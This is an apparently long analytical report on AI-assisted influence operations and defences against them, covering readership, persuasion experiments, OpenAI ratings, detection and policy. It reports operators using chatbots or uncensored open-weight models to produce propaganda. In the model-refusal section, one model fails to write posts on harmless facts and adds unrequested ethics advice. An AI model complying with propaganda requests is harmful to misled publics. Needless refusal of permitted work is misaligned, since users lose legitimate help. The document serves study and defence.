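The study also covered low-quality news sites, a much larger group that fails basic standards of reporting and transparency. The median county with no newspaper had 721 visits per million requests, against 1,302 in counties with one paper and 1,461 in counties with more. The gap shrinks to about 18 visits when averages are used instead of medians, probably because a few thinly populated news deserts have very high rates. Across the three comparisons, the margins of error are consistent with at most about 160 extra visits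 per million in news deserts, roughly a tenth of the usual level elsewhere. A much higher rate in news deserts is therefore unlikely, but a modestly higher one is possible.

People in news deserts read more national news, although only one of the three comparisons was statistically significant. The significant difference was about as large as the one between Philadelphia and New York. National outlets won't report on a county's school board, but they do employ editors, so they may replace some of the scrutiny that residents lose locally.

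Both studies have the same gaps in their data. Browsing records don't include headlines that people read in Facebook groups without clicking, and Medill's survey found that two in five people in news deserts use such groups every day. The Edge data came from desktop computers, whose users tend to be older. In 2022 Metric Media also mailed printed papers to people's homes, and browsing records don't include those either.

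The more serious problem is that both studies predate ChatGPT, and the sites they covered mostly filled templates with public data. A site with a steady supply of readable articles might keep its visitors longer. The newer evidence is about which sites readers prefer, not which ones they visit. Yale Alumni Magazine describes a study led by the political scientist Kevin DeLuca, in which almost half of readers preferred algorithmically generated local sites to traditional ones. Readers who reach such a site may well stay, but the Pravda network's barely visited sites show that attracting them can be hard.

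### Stories that leave the site

Penny Abernathy, lead author on Medill's 2022 local news report, argued that the owners want to publish something so divisive that social media users pick it up, rather than build a steady readership. In May 2022 West Cook News, a Metric Media site about Chicago's western suburbs, falsely reported that a high school in Oak Park was introducing race-based grading. The school denied it, but the story spread widely on social media and through national conservative outlets.

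Nikki Usher, who studies journalism at the University of San Diego, told the Local News Initiative that such cases are rare and that any local story has only a slim chance of going viral. The Oak Park case is also weak evidence that news deserts are especially vulnerable, because it concerned a suburb of one of the country's largest cities and most of the people who spread the story lived elsewhere.

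The Stanford data also support this. The fake local articles that people read were, on average, about places roughly 500 miles from where they lived. For genuine local news, the average was about 600 miles. People seem to come across individual local stories, true or false, without regularly reading a paper from that place. If so, whether the town named on the masthead has a real newspaper makes little difference to who reads a fake story, though it may affect how soon someone refutes it.

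### What the Breakout ratings reward

The Breakout Scale tracks the spread of material between communities, so it should capture stories that leave their original site. OpenAI has given its highest ratings to operations that got their material into real outlets, and mostly lower ratings to those that relied on their own social media accounts.

| Operation | Operators' own channels | Outside outlets | Rating |
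|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Posts on X with little or no response | None found | 1 |
| "Stop News" | About 255,000 views on YouTube, 172 followers on X | None that knowingly took part | 2 |
| "International Burke Institute" | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | None reported | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food" | 1.4 million subscribers on Rybar's main channel | None found | Top of 3 |
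| "No Bell" | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers, others with almost none | African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Trolling Stone" | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers each | Regional news sites in Argentina | Low 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | Research centre with more than 60 articles | Peruvian and Polish media | 5 |

An operation linked to a channel with 1.4 million subscribers therefore rates below "Trolling Stone", even though OpenAI found that Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions each. Nobody outside the Argentinian sites that published Trolling Stone's articles knows how many people read them.

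The rating for "Stop News" depended heavily on how its articles were placed. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) cut the rating from 3 to 2 because the operation's partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. The articles had appeared on those sites either way, and the same people could have read them. The lower rating reflects a change in the evidence about whether the sites had agreed to publish them.

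Planted articles thus rate highly even if few people read them. Because minor outlets are the most likely to accept an article without checking it, the scale itself creates part of the link between thin editorial scrutiny and high ratings.

It isn't wholly an artefact, since OpenAI's comparison of its October 2026 cases also favoured established outlets over fake accounts. But the ratings are only ranks, so a 4 doesn't mean twice the audience of a 2.

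The rating of 5 for "Dark Clark" was also partly luck. A politician's reaction matters because it can start a public argument, but the same trick with the same readership would have rated a 4 if no politician had noticed.

### Seven posts from one prompt

"Fish Food" gives an unusually clear view of what determines an audience on social media. A Russian-speaking user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for a batch of short English comments, and the model produced seven from a single prompt. OpenAI found that six X accounts had each posted one of them.

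The most-viewed post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The same prompt had produced both texts, so OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write them.

The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its post had more than 2,600 times as many views. The larger account's post got one view for every four followers, compared with one for every 15 on the smaller account. X may have recommended the larger account's post to people who did not follow it.

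This was not a controlled experiment. The seven texts differed, and one may have been better. Six accounts are also too few to separate the effect of followers from other things that popular accounts do well, such as posting at the right time. Still, small differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The result suggests that a new account would have little influence in a neglected place. At the small account's rate of views, a page with 300 followers would get about 20 views per post. A neglected town may have no reporter to contradict the post, but hardly anyone there will see it. An operation can reach people faster through an account that already has an audience, but those followers are probably spread across the whole country or several countries.

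### Views without engagement

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reached a similar conclusion from nine operations, most of them Russian or Chinese. They found that AI had increased the speed and volume of production, but quality stayed low and the operations still had limited ability to reach genuine audiences. For example, Operation Undercut, a Russian-aligned campaign, spread AI-made cartoons and videos before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. The only visible engagement came from its own accounts and others that amplified it.

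Sadek and Fulde-Hardy based their judgement on engagement, which includes likes, comments and shares. That measure works well for "Operation Undercut" but less well for "Shadow Play", a network of at least 30 YouTube channels promoting China. The network had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers in total. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which first exposed it, had counted more than 4,500 videos by 2023, so the average video may have had well over 20,000 views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discounted the view and subscriber counts because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

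Automated viewing could have inflated the totals, and a real audience of that size would normally leave some comments. But people often watch videos without reacting to them. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, calls engagement from third parties an imperfect but important indicator of an operation's impact, which seems about right. Low engagement is good evidence that people aren't passing a story on, but weaker evidence that they haven't seen it.

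Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found minimal engagement with posts from the Russian operation CopyCop, while VIGINUM judged that the operation had already achieved very high visibility. They were probably looking at different parts of it. The fake newspapers' own posts attract little attention, but the stories they help to launder can reach millions once well-known influencers repeat them.

None of this directly tests whether thin coverage helps. Most of the nine operations targeted the United States, Europe or international audiences, where many researchers were watching. Low reach there doesn't rule out high reach in places where nobody measured it.

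### How far AI-written propaganda persuades

Once someone reads an article, the effect can be large. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six real articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Russia or Iran. They gave GPT-3, released in 2020, a sentence or two from each original and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and asked it to write three articles on each subject.

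The researchers summed up the main claim on each subject in one sentence. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and another was that the United States had attacked Syria to control an oil-rich region. Each respondent read articles on two subjects and rated the claims for all six, so the ratings for the other four served as the comparison.

| What respondents had read on the subject | Share who agreed with the claim |
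|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| A GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| A GPT-3 article, after a person removed two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| A GPT-3 article from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each subject, from a better-written prompt | 52.7% |

A single GPT-3 article therefore raised agreement by 19 percentage points, winning over about a quarter of the people who would not otherwise have agreed. The last row probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because the researchers picked the best articles after seeing how readers responded. A propagandist would have to guess which articles were most persuasive or run a survey.

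Later studies suggest that the results were not unique to GPT-3. Wack and colleagues found in 2025 that AI-written articles that DC Weekly had published were persuasive, about as much as the site's earlier copied ones. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) cite a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people. They also asked three newer models to write propaganda on 1,000 subjects. Their software classified 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. No readers took part, so this tested only the models' style and compliance.

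These experiments measure the best case for an operator. Every respondent received the article, had a reason to finish it and answered questions immediately. Outside a survey, most people would never open it, and those who did might forget it within days or see the claim contradicted. Respondents who agreed that Saudi Arabia offered money for a wall also would not necessarily change their vote.

### Whether unfamiliar subjects make persuasion easier

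The argument for targeting neglected subjects assumes that readers who know little are easier to persuade. An example with invented numbers shows why that is plausible. Suppose an article doubles the odds that a reader gives to a claim. Someone who has never heard of the subject and gives the claim a 50% chance of being true would move to 67%. Someone who has read several denials and gives it a 5% chance would move to less than 10%. The uninformed reader's estimate rises by almost four times as many percentage points.

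Thin coverage could also reduce readership and belief. A person who has never heard of a foreign dispute may not care enough to read to the end, or may distrust an unfamiliar claim from an unfamiliar source. Experiments would be needed to show which effect is stronger. Goldstein and colleagues, who ran the best-known one, left to future research how persuasion varies with a subject's prominence and with what readers already know.

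They found no substantial differences in the effect between people who followed the news a lot and people who followed it little, or between other social groups. This hints that general ignorance does not make people easier to persuade, because otherwise the light news readers should have changed their views more. But even keen news readers may have known very little about Saudi funding for the wall, so the whole sample could have been poorly informed on these subjects.

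An experiment on better-known subjects produced much smaller effects. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a study by Spitale and colleagues, in which 697 people in five English-speaking countries judged whether tweets on subjects including vaccines and climate change were true. Most readers evidently recognised the false tweets, scoring 0.92 out of 1 on those written by humans and 0.89 on those written by GPT-3.

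The contrast with Goldstein's results fits the idea that prior knowledge protects people, but it can't prove it because the two studies measured different things. The other study asked people to spot falsehoods in tweets, while Goldstein's asked whether they agreed with a claim after reading an article. Some of Goldstein's claims were also debatable rather than plainly false. A proper test would show everyone the same article but give half of them a short, accurate briefing first.

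### What readers make of a fake local site

Persuasion also depends on whether readers trust the publisher. The Tow Center (2022) asked 90 people in 35 states and the District of Columbia to use a site from Metric Media or a related network for six days in June 2021. It matched each person to the nearest available site and did not tell them that journalists had accused the sites of hiding a political agenda. None had come across their site before, which fits the browsing studies.

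More than a third had a good first impression, mostly because the sites looked clean and had no paywall. By the end, more than two thirds had a bad impression. The most common complaints were that the homepage never changed, that most articles were automated lists of figures, and that the sites ignored real local events. However, people who follow a link from Facebook see such a site only once, so their first impression may matter more.

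Most participants thought the sites untrustworthy, yet a very narrow majority rated the coverage fair and balanced, and most said the sites had covered political information well. Some took the automated articles as a sign of neutrality because the articles contained so many numbers. Most did not look up who owned their site until the researchers asked them to. None of those who already found their site trustworthy and unbiased changed their minds after learning how little the owners disclosed.

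The sample was small, and the researchers did not intend it to represent the public. A third of the participants came from Texas and Illinois because the sites there still published regularly. The Tow Center also chose people interested in local news, who may notice a poor imitation sooner than others would.

AI could address the complaint about stale homepages with little effort, as it did for DC Weekly, which more than doubled its output. The lack of local events would be harder to fix. DC Weekly's software rewrote stories that other outlets had already reported, and a news desert may have no local stories to rewrite. The site would then have to invent events or leave them out. Residents would spot an invented fire or council vote more easily than an invented yacht purchase in Ukraine, so a fake paper may be least convincing in the places where it has no competition.

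### Few votes and distant sponsors

Supporters of the neglect argument respond to the evidence of low readership partly by arguing that an operator doesn't need many readers to affect a small contest. New York Times reporters made this point about Metric Media's focus on small towns, in an investigation that the Tow Center quotes.

A small contest takes fewer votes to swing, but an operator also wins fewer votes there if the same share of adults read the fake article. Suppose 3.7% of adults read it, as in the Stanford study, and it convinces 19.1% of them of its claim, as in Goldstein's experiment. Both assumptions are generous. In a town of 10,000 adults, 370 would read the article and 71 would be convinced. If all 71 voted and changed sides because of it, the margin would shift by 142 votes, or 1.4 percentage points at full turnout. In a county of a million adults, the shift would be about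 14,000 votes, which is also 1.4 points.

Small contests could still favour an operator. Voters often know almost nothing about school board candidates, so a single accusation may influence them more than it would in a Senate race. One Facebook group might also include a large share of a small town, so a single post could reach far more than 3.7% of the adults. But no study has measured how many votes a fake local news site has changed.

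The other reply is that operators may care more about sponsors than readers. NPR reports that the Russians behind "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT to update their bosses. The operators of "Trolling Stone" had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account and send daily progress reports. They could follow both instructions even if no one read the posts. An operator who has to show results needs something to attach to a report, such as a link to a newspaper article or a photograph of a school event.

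That would explain why operations continue with almost no audience, but writing reports is normal in any organisation. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI mostly did not see the "Dark Clark" operators using its models to create campaign material. They may have produced it elsewhere and used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, which would make the reports look more important than they were. Some operators also reported failures. The Chinese user who asked ChatGPT to polish a report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

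If sponsors are the main audience, editors matter much more than readers. A manager in Moscow will probably be more impressed by an article in an established South African newspaper than by one on a fake news site for a town with no newspaper, even if both articles have the same number of readers.

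## Which defences work where scrutiny is thin

When an editor rejects a submission from an invented professor, the operator loses both readers and a link to show a manager. Deleting a page with 300 followers does the operator very little harm. The two defences reflect different views of how to counter influence operations.

Some argue that companies and governments should find and remove operations, because they have investigators, technical records and the power to close accounts, and a single investigation can protect readers in several countries. Others would rather restore scrutiny where it has been lost, by paying reporters and fact-checkers and helping editors check who is writing to them. They point out that removal can start only after someone finds the operation, which is probably least likely where scrutiny is thin. But scrutiny costs money every year in every place, including the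 many that no operator has ever targeted.

### Account bans and shared leads

Sharing leads can make up for a lack of local reporters. OpenAI discovered "No Bell" because Meta passed it a lead. It started investigating "Stop News" after reading a public threat report from Meta (OpenAI, 2024).

A company can remove only what it controls. When OpenAI banned the accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, it stopped some social media posts, but its models had not written the articles on the institute's website. The site stayed up and kept publishing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and still listed UNICEF as a partner after UNICEF denied the partnership. Banned operators can also come back. A year after OpenAI exposed "Stop News", it caught the operation trying to use its models again, along with other companies' AI tools.

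Social platforms probably do more to disrupt operators than AI developers do, because operators need an account to post on X but can write without ChatGPT. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts within days, by its operators' own count, and most of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement. New accounts rarely attract much attention, so the removals may explain only part of the low engagement.

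Platform bans still work when operators use open-weight models. The AI developer then has no account to close, but Meta can still see that one person in Russia runs several "Kenyan" pages. Articles on a newspaper's own website and most private messages remain out of its reach.

Bans can also suppress speech, because operators can turn them against their critics. The Chinese user told ChatGPT that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of reports about his replies. When OpenAI checked, X had restricted his account, but OpenAI could not confirm that the reports were the reason. The user also said that operators had sent a platform forged US county court documents to try to get content removed. This abuse is easier on a platform that acts quickly on weak evidence, and probably easiest in a language that none of its moderators can read.

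### Model refusals

InfoOps Bench, by Quelle and colleagues, tests whether AI models will write state propaganda. The researchers update it each week from about a million articles and posts. They select 50 claims that would do serious harm if many people believed them, and leave out of the scoring any that a fact-check finds true. They ask each model in four ways for a social media post supporting each claim, from a plain request to one that casts the model as a news influencer. A separate model judges the answers, and it agreed with human judges 92% of the time.

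Quelle and colleagues also tested whether careful models were simply avoiding politics. They asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 accurate statements critical of China. The table gives the percentage of answers from selected models in July 2026 that kept the claim at full strength or strengthened it.

| Model | State-linked claims | Harmless facts | Accurate criticism of China |
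|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 91 | 86 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 97 | 98 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted propaganda best, but it also failed to write a straightforward post for about three in ten harmless facts, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. That is a nuisance for an honest campaigner or small newspaper. Kimi K3 is less careful than it looks, because it treated accurate criticism of China much as it treated propaganda. Its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests on that subject before the model could answer.

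Speakers of small languages may get less protection than these figures suggest, because all the prompts were in English and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. Protection can also weaken with a new release. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13% of requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

Operators can go ahead after a refusal from ChatGPT, as the campaign against Takaichi showed, but the user's later progress report named the campaign's hashtags, which OpenAI could then search for. An operator with an open-weight model gives the developer no such information and, like CopyCop with its uncensored Llama 3, may meet no refusals either.

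Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into disrupting campaigns. He suggests that AI personas may be detectable because they stay in character more consistently than people do, but he did not build a detector to test this.

### Recognising AI-written campaigns

Investigators can also study what an operation has published, whichever model wrote it. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, compared 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in the CopyCop network with 2,385 articles on similar subjects that the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France published in the same twelve months.

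The strongest evidence was text that the operators had forgotten to delete. One article ended with the model's checklist of how it had handled ten instructions, such as rewriting an existing article in French, not mentioning other media, condemning President Macron and speaking well of Vladimir Putin. Software found leftover text on 50 of the 84 sites. In 81 articles, this text gave the model an identity, such as an expert with 30 years' experience. Another 115 had comments on the model's task, and 42 had stray English. Together these articles make up about 9% of the collection. Icard and colleagues call the counts approximate because they did not compare the software's results with human judgements.

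The articles also differed from newspaper articles in ways that match the checklist. About 11% of their sentences contained quotations, against 32% in the newspapers. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles.

To find out which model had written the articles, the researchers asked seven models to rewrite both collections. They assumed that a model changes AI-written text less than human writing, because AI text already resembles what the model would write. Five models changed the CopyCop articles less, including the three Llama 3 versions that Recorded Future had named as likely sources. But the difference was largest for a Mistral model that nobody had suspected, so the test supports the Llama attribution but doesn't rule out Mistral.

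These differences between averages are a poor guide to any single article. On average across the seven models, an article's origin explained only about 2% of the variation in how heavily the models edited it. If the scores in both collections were normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 56% of articles correctly, barely better than chance. The most sensitive model would do better, but an editor who rejected articles on this basis would still turn away many honest writers.

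Open-weight models weaken this defence less than they weaken refusals, since the researchers need only the published text. But better models will probably leave fewer checklists behind. Icard and colleagues also started from sites that other investigators had already exposed, and they needed a large collection of genuine news for comparison, which a language with few newspapers may not have. The test also takes about 95 hours of computing on a graphics processor for each model.

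### Sanctions and domain seizures

Governments can act against websites that no platform controls. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 domains used by Doppelganger, the Russian operation that imitates real newspapers. Such seizures don't require help from an AI developer. Sanctions may even matter more to an operator who runs a model privately, because someone has to pay for the servers.

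The operators have mostly carried on despite sanctions and website seizures. CopyCop added at least 200 sites after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Storm-1516's Moscow sponsor at the end of 2024. Storm-1516 was spreading videos about American Senate candidates ten months after the European Union imposed sanctions on John Mark Dougan. There might have been more sites and videos without the sanctions. Seizing a website probably delays an operation by only days, because replacing the site is so cheap.

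Disclosure seems to lead individual sites to close. By August 2026 all 84 websites in the French study had shut down, many of them while the researchers were still collecting articles. But operators can open other sites under new names.

How much a government restricts speech depends on what it removes. A court that seizes a fake copy of a newspaper's website protects the newspaper and its readers. A ban on a whole outlet, such as the EU's on RT, also takes accurate articles away from adults who want to read them and know who publishes them. Neither measure does much about a small African or Argentinian website that has accepted a planted article, and few people would want a foreign government to seize such a site.

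### Public money for local reporters

Subsidies for journalism are the most direct way to restore scrutiny in a news desert. In Britain the BBC pays for about 165 reporters who cover local councils and share their work with other news outlets. The scheme costs up to £8 million a year, or at most about £48,000 per reporter.

At that price, one reporter in each of America's 238 news deserts would cost about £11.5 million a year. Raising the whole country from 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 people to the 40 it had in 2002 would take about 110,000 more journalists and cost over £5 billion a year. A government could afford to put a reporter in every news desert but would struggle to rebuild the lost newsrooms.

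Some American states have started to use their advertising budgets to support local news. According to Rebuild Local News, Maryland's legislature was the first to reserve part of its state's advertising for local newsrooms, and Vermont's governor was the first to give local news priority by executive order. The organisation estimates that a shortage of local journalists costs communities at least $1.1 billion a year in higher borrowing costs. But it campaigns for these subsidies, and states with fewer journalists may pay more to borrow for other reasons.

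Subscriptions can pay for reporters in a large city. The Baltimore Banner, founded in 2022, has 100 journalists and 82,000 paying subscribers, or 820 per journalist. In a rural county of 4,000 households, about one in five would have to subscribe to support one reporter at that ratio.

Subsidies for local news are a plausible but indirect defence against influence operations. A reporter could publicise an official's denial, as journalists in Bucks County did when the false ballot video appeared. But residents of news deserts did not visit fake local sites more than other people, so a new reporter might have few readers to win back from those sites. Real newspapers can also publish an operation's material themselves. A small Florida paper ran a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" warning Americans about the war with Iran. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes Hoskins as one of seven invented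 Iranian bylines. Money for another reporter would not have stopped that column unless someone had checked who Hoskins was.

Public money also gives officials power over the press. A governor who can direct advertising by executive order can probably withdraw it the same way after a critical story. The BBC's scheme reduces this risk by putting a broadcaster between the government and the reporters. Someone also has to decide which outlets count as local news, and a rule strict enough to exclude fake sites may exclude a genuine one with a single unpaid editor.

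### Checking an unknown author

Checking unsolicited authors takes much less work. Godsin's biography contained five details an editor could look up, and Code for Africa and OpenAI checked all five, according to Vanguard.

| What the biography offered | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A doctorate from the University of Bergen | Search the university library and Norway's research database | No trace of him |
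| A master's degree in International Crisis Management from the University of Oslo | Ask the university | No such programme, and no student of that name |
| A post at the International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies | Write to the centre | The email bounced, and the contact form did not work |
| Several books | Search catalogues | None found |
| A photograph | Search for the image | A law student in St Petersburg |

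The centre's website was another clue. It gave 2022 as the founding date, but its domain was registered only in 2025, after Godsin's byline had begun to appear.

An outlet needs to check each writer only once. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four invented journalists. If a check takes half an hour, it could have checked all four in two hours. It would also have had to check its genuine new contributors, but an editor who receives hundreds of pitches could check only the writers whose articles the outlet intends to publish.

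Editors could also share a list of exposed bylines. The byline "Michael Harrison" was exposed in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). OpenAI named it again in October as part of "Bogus Bylines". A shared list would not have exposed the other six names, but it could have prompted editors to check similar pitches.

Some outlets have accepted more than one invented author. Capital FM in Kenya ran a Godsin article after publishing work by "Yi Fan", a pro-Chinese persona that investigators exposed in 2023. Vanguard in Nigeria and Na Mira do Crime in Angola had both published work by another invented writer, "João Fabunmi". Training a few such outlets might therefore prevent more planted articles than giving general guidance to every newsroom.

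A careful impostor can pass some of these checks. Al Jazeera found that a supposed geopolitical expert, whose articles had appeared in more than a dozen African countries, used the face of a dead schoolteacher and football referee from Bangui. FIFA had listed the man in its 2020 obituaries, and pictures of his funeral helped reporters prove that the expert did not exist. An image search might have led an editor to a real man in the right region. At the time, a video call would have been a better test, but operators can now make talking videos of people who do not exist. Neither test would have exposed the genuine researchers at the "Social Research Center".

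Checks also do nothing when an outlet doesn't want to find problems or when it sells the space. Nine of the 27 websites that carried Godsin's work were actively pro-Russian. The South African, which had run his piece as paid content, removed it after the exposure and promised tighter control over such material.

For these outlets, it may be better to intervene with the companies that republish their articles. Microsoft's news portal MSN carried at least nine of Godsin's articles, all from Independent Media, and had removed two of them by March 2026. Microsoft could review everything it takes from a publisher with that record, which would keep such articles from MSN's readers without closing the newspaper. But it would also make it harder for honest journalists at the same company to reach those readers.

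Author checks also make it harder for new writers with no publication record, and dissidents who need a pseudonym, to get published. An editor can learn a writer's name in confidence and publish the work under a pseudonym, but the writer has to trust the editor. *Beyond Bots*, from DAIDAC, a research centre at a West African journalism non-profit, argues that exposing a false author can also do harm, because readers who learn that a familiar columnist never existed may start to doubt every other byline.

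### Moderators and fact-checkers in small languages

Meta had two Latvian-speaking reviewers. It would need two more to keep one on duty at all hours, and hiring them would cost a company of its size almost nothing. The larger team would probably spot suspicious accounts sooner, but it could do little about a false article that doesn't break Meta's rules.

Fact-checkers deal with such articles, and there is good evidence that their work changes beliefs. In 2020 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested real fact-checks at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. On average, reading a fact-check moved people's beliefs 0.59 points closer to the truth on a five-point scale, while reading only the false claim moved them less than 0.07 points the other way. Most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

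Three of those countries have hosted operations described earlier, so the result is more relevant to planted articles than one from a purely American study would be. But every participant saw the fact-check. Outside an experiment, people who saw the false claim may never see the correction, particularly if it is in English and they read Swahili or Quechua. Translating existing fact-checks with AI would be a cheap remedy, provided a fluent speaker reads the translation first.

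Fact-checkers also need the freedom to publish. Those in Ethiopia and Mali work under press restrictions, and a government that funds fact-checkers may expect them not to check its own statements. Moderators sometimes remove genuine posts, but those fluent in the language of the posts should do so less often.

### Filling data voids

The obvious remedy for a data void is to publish reliable information on the subject. The best evidence that this helps comes from Alyukov and colleagues, who asked chatbots about supposed American biological weapons laboratories. A chatbot cited the Pravda network on the claim about Armenia, but none did on the Ukrainian version, which has been heavily debunked. This comparison covered two subjects at one moment, so it can't show that new articles about Armenia would have changed the answers.

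A proper trial would be cheap. Researchers could find 100 obscure false claims that chatbots repeat, publish short, well-sourced articles about 50 of them chosen at random, and ask the chatbots the same questions a month later. If the chatbots stopped repeating the claims with new articles but kept repeating the others, the articles would be the cause.

Publishers who do this work have to decide which rumours deserve an answer. Debunking a rumour can introduce it to people who would never have seen it, and a careless headline may repeat the falsehood, as Newsweek's did after the Sutherland Springs shooting. Publishers also need to know which questions lack good sources, and search and chatbot companies could tell them without revealing who asked.

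Companies can change how their software handles questions on topics that get little scrutiny. Since 2021 Google has shown a notice on some searches where the results are changing quickly. A chatbot could give a similar warning, or decline to answer, when its only sources are unfamiliar sites that copy one another. It could also block known propaganda sites, though that would give a few companies more control over which publishers people encounter. Publishing new articles raises almost no such concern, since it adds to what people can read.

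### Training readers

Training has worked better in some places than others. In a study published in 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips made Americans 26.5% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and a highly educated online sample in India 17.5% better. They had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

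Sumitra Badrinathan tried a more intensive version in the Indian state of Bihar in 2019. Trainers spent about an hour with each participant in person, but on average participants became no better at recognising false stories. A later programme gave teenagers in Bihar's villages repeated classes over several months. They became better at recognising false stories, and the improvement remained four months later. Repeated teaching may therefore help where local scrutiny is thin and a page of tips does not work, but it needs teachers, classrooms and months of work.

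Early warnings try to prepare people before they meet a false claim. In a 2022 study, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about common tricks, such as emotional language and false choices, and showed them as advertisements on YouTube. People who had seen a video were about five percentage points better at recognising the trick when asked within a day. The gain is small, but advertisements are cheap and don't depend on a local newspaper. Recognising a trick in a test is easier than noticing it in a real article, and a politely written planted essay attributed to a professor may not use one.

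Teaching people to be suspicious may make them doubt accurate news too. A government that runs the lessons could also use them to discredit its critics, so independent teachers and published course materials are worth having.

### Labels on AI-written text

Lawmakers in the EU and the US have proposed or passed rules that require labels on AI-generated content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether such labels make a message less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans a message from GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as importing medicines or letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

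The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling a message as AI-written changed support by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the lack of effect was not because people ignored the label.

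The experiment is unusually relevant to thin coverage because the researchers chose policies that people had heard little about. Familiarity with the policy made no significant difference to the label's effect. But the researchers corrected factual errors in the messages and called the AI an expert, which may have reassured some readers. A plainer label on a false article might have a different effect.

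AI labels would be a weak defence even if readers cared about them, because a covert operator has no reason to add one. A developer can build a label or hidden mark into its own product, but an operator who runs an open-weight model can use a version without it. A labelling rule also burdens honest people who use AI to translate or polish their writing. A label naming the hidden sponsor would be more useful to readers, but someone would first have to identify the sponsor.

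### Cuts and additions since 2025

The US government has closed or cut several units that used to expose foreign influence operations. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, which had replaced a centre whose mandate Congress let lapse in December 2024. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced in August that she would cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

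Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the State Department's office of having helped to silence Americans. That is a real concern when officials press platforms to remove citizens' posts. It applies much less when they publicly attribute a video to Russia, as US agencies did with the Bucks County ballot video in October 2024, because that removes nothing. Before the 2026 midterms, the two lawmakers who described a Russian campaign against candidates for Congress were both Democrats, which probably made some Republican voters less inclined to believe them.

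Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, while keeping its partners elsewhere for now. The replacement, Community Notes, lets volunteers write corrections, which Meta publishes only when people who usually disagree find them helpful. This protects against one side controlling the notes, but it needs enough volunteers who have seen the post. A false story in a small county's Facebook group, or in a language with few users, may never reach enough of them.

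In November 2025, by contrast, the European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a package of plans that includes a centre for sharing information between member states, a network of fact-checkers working in all the EU's official languages, and support for independent and local journalism. The network could matter more to Latvian and Maltese speakers than anything Meta has done, if it gets enough money to hire people. It does not directly help readers of Swahili or Quechua.

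### The defences compared

In the table, "measured" means an experiment has tested the defence's effect on readers in conditions close to that environment. "Measured elsewhere" means the experiment took place in quite different conditions. "Plausible" means a good argument or indirect evidence supports the defence, and "weak" means it probably does little in that environment.

| Defence | News deserts | Little-covered foreign disputes | Small languages | Data voids | Cost in speech or press freedom |
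|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans and shared leads | Plausible | Weak against planted articles | Plausible | Weak | Operators can use false reports to silence critics |
| Model refusals | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Some models also avoid harmless political posts |
| Recognising AI-written campaigns | Plausible | Plausible | Weak where there is little genuine news to compare | Plausible | False accusations against honest writers |
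| Sanctions and domain seizures | Plausible | Weak against planted articles | Plausible | Plausible | Governments choose which publishers to block |
| Public money for reporters | Plausible | Weak | Plausible | Plausible for local subjects | Officials gain influence over newspapers |
| Author checks | Weak against fake sites | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Harder for new and pseudonymous writers to publish |
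| More moderators | Plausible | Weak | Plausible | Weak | Some wrongful removals, fewer if moderators are fluent |
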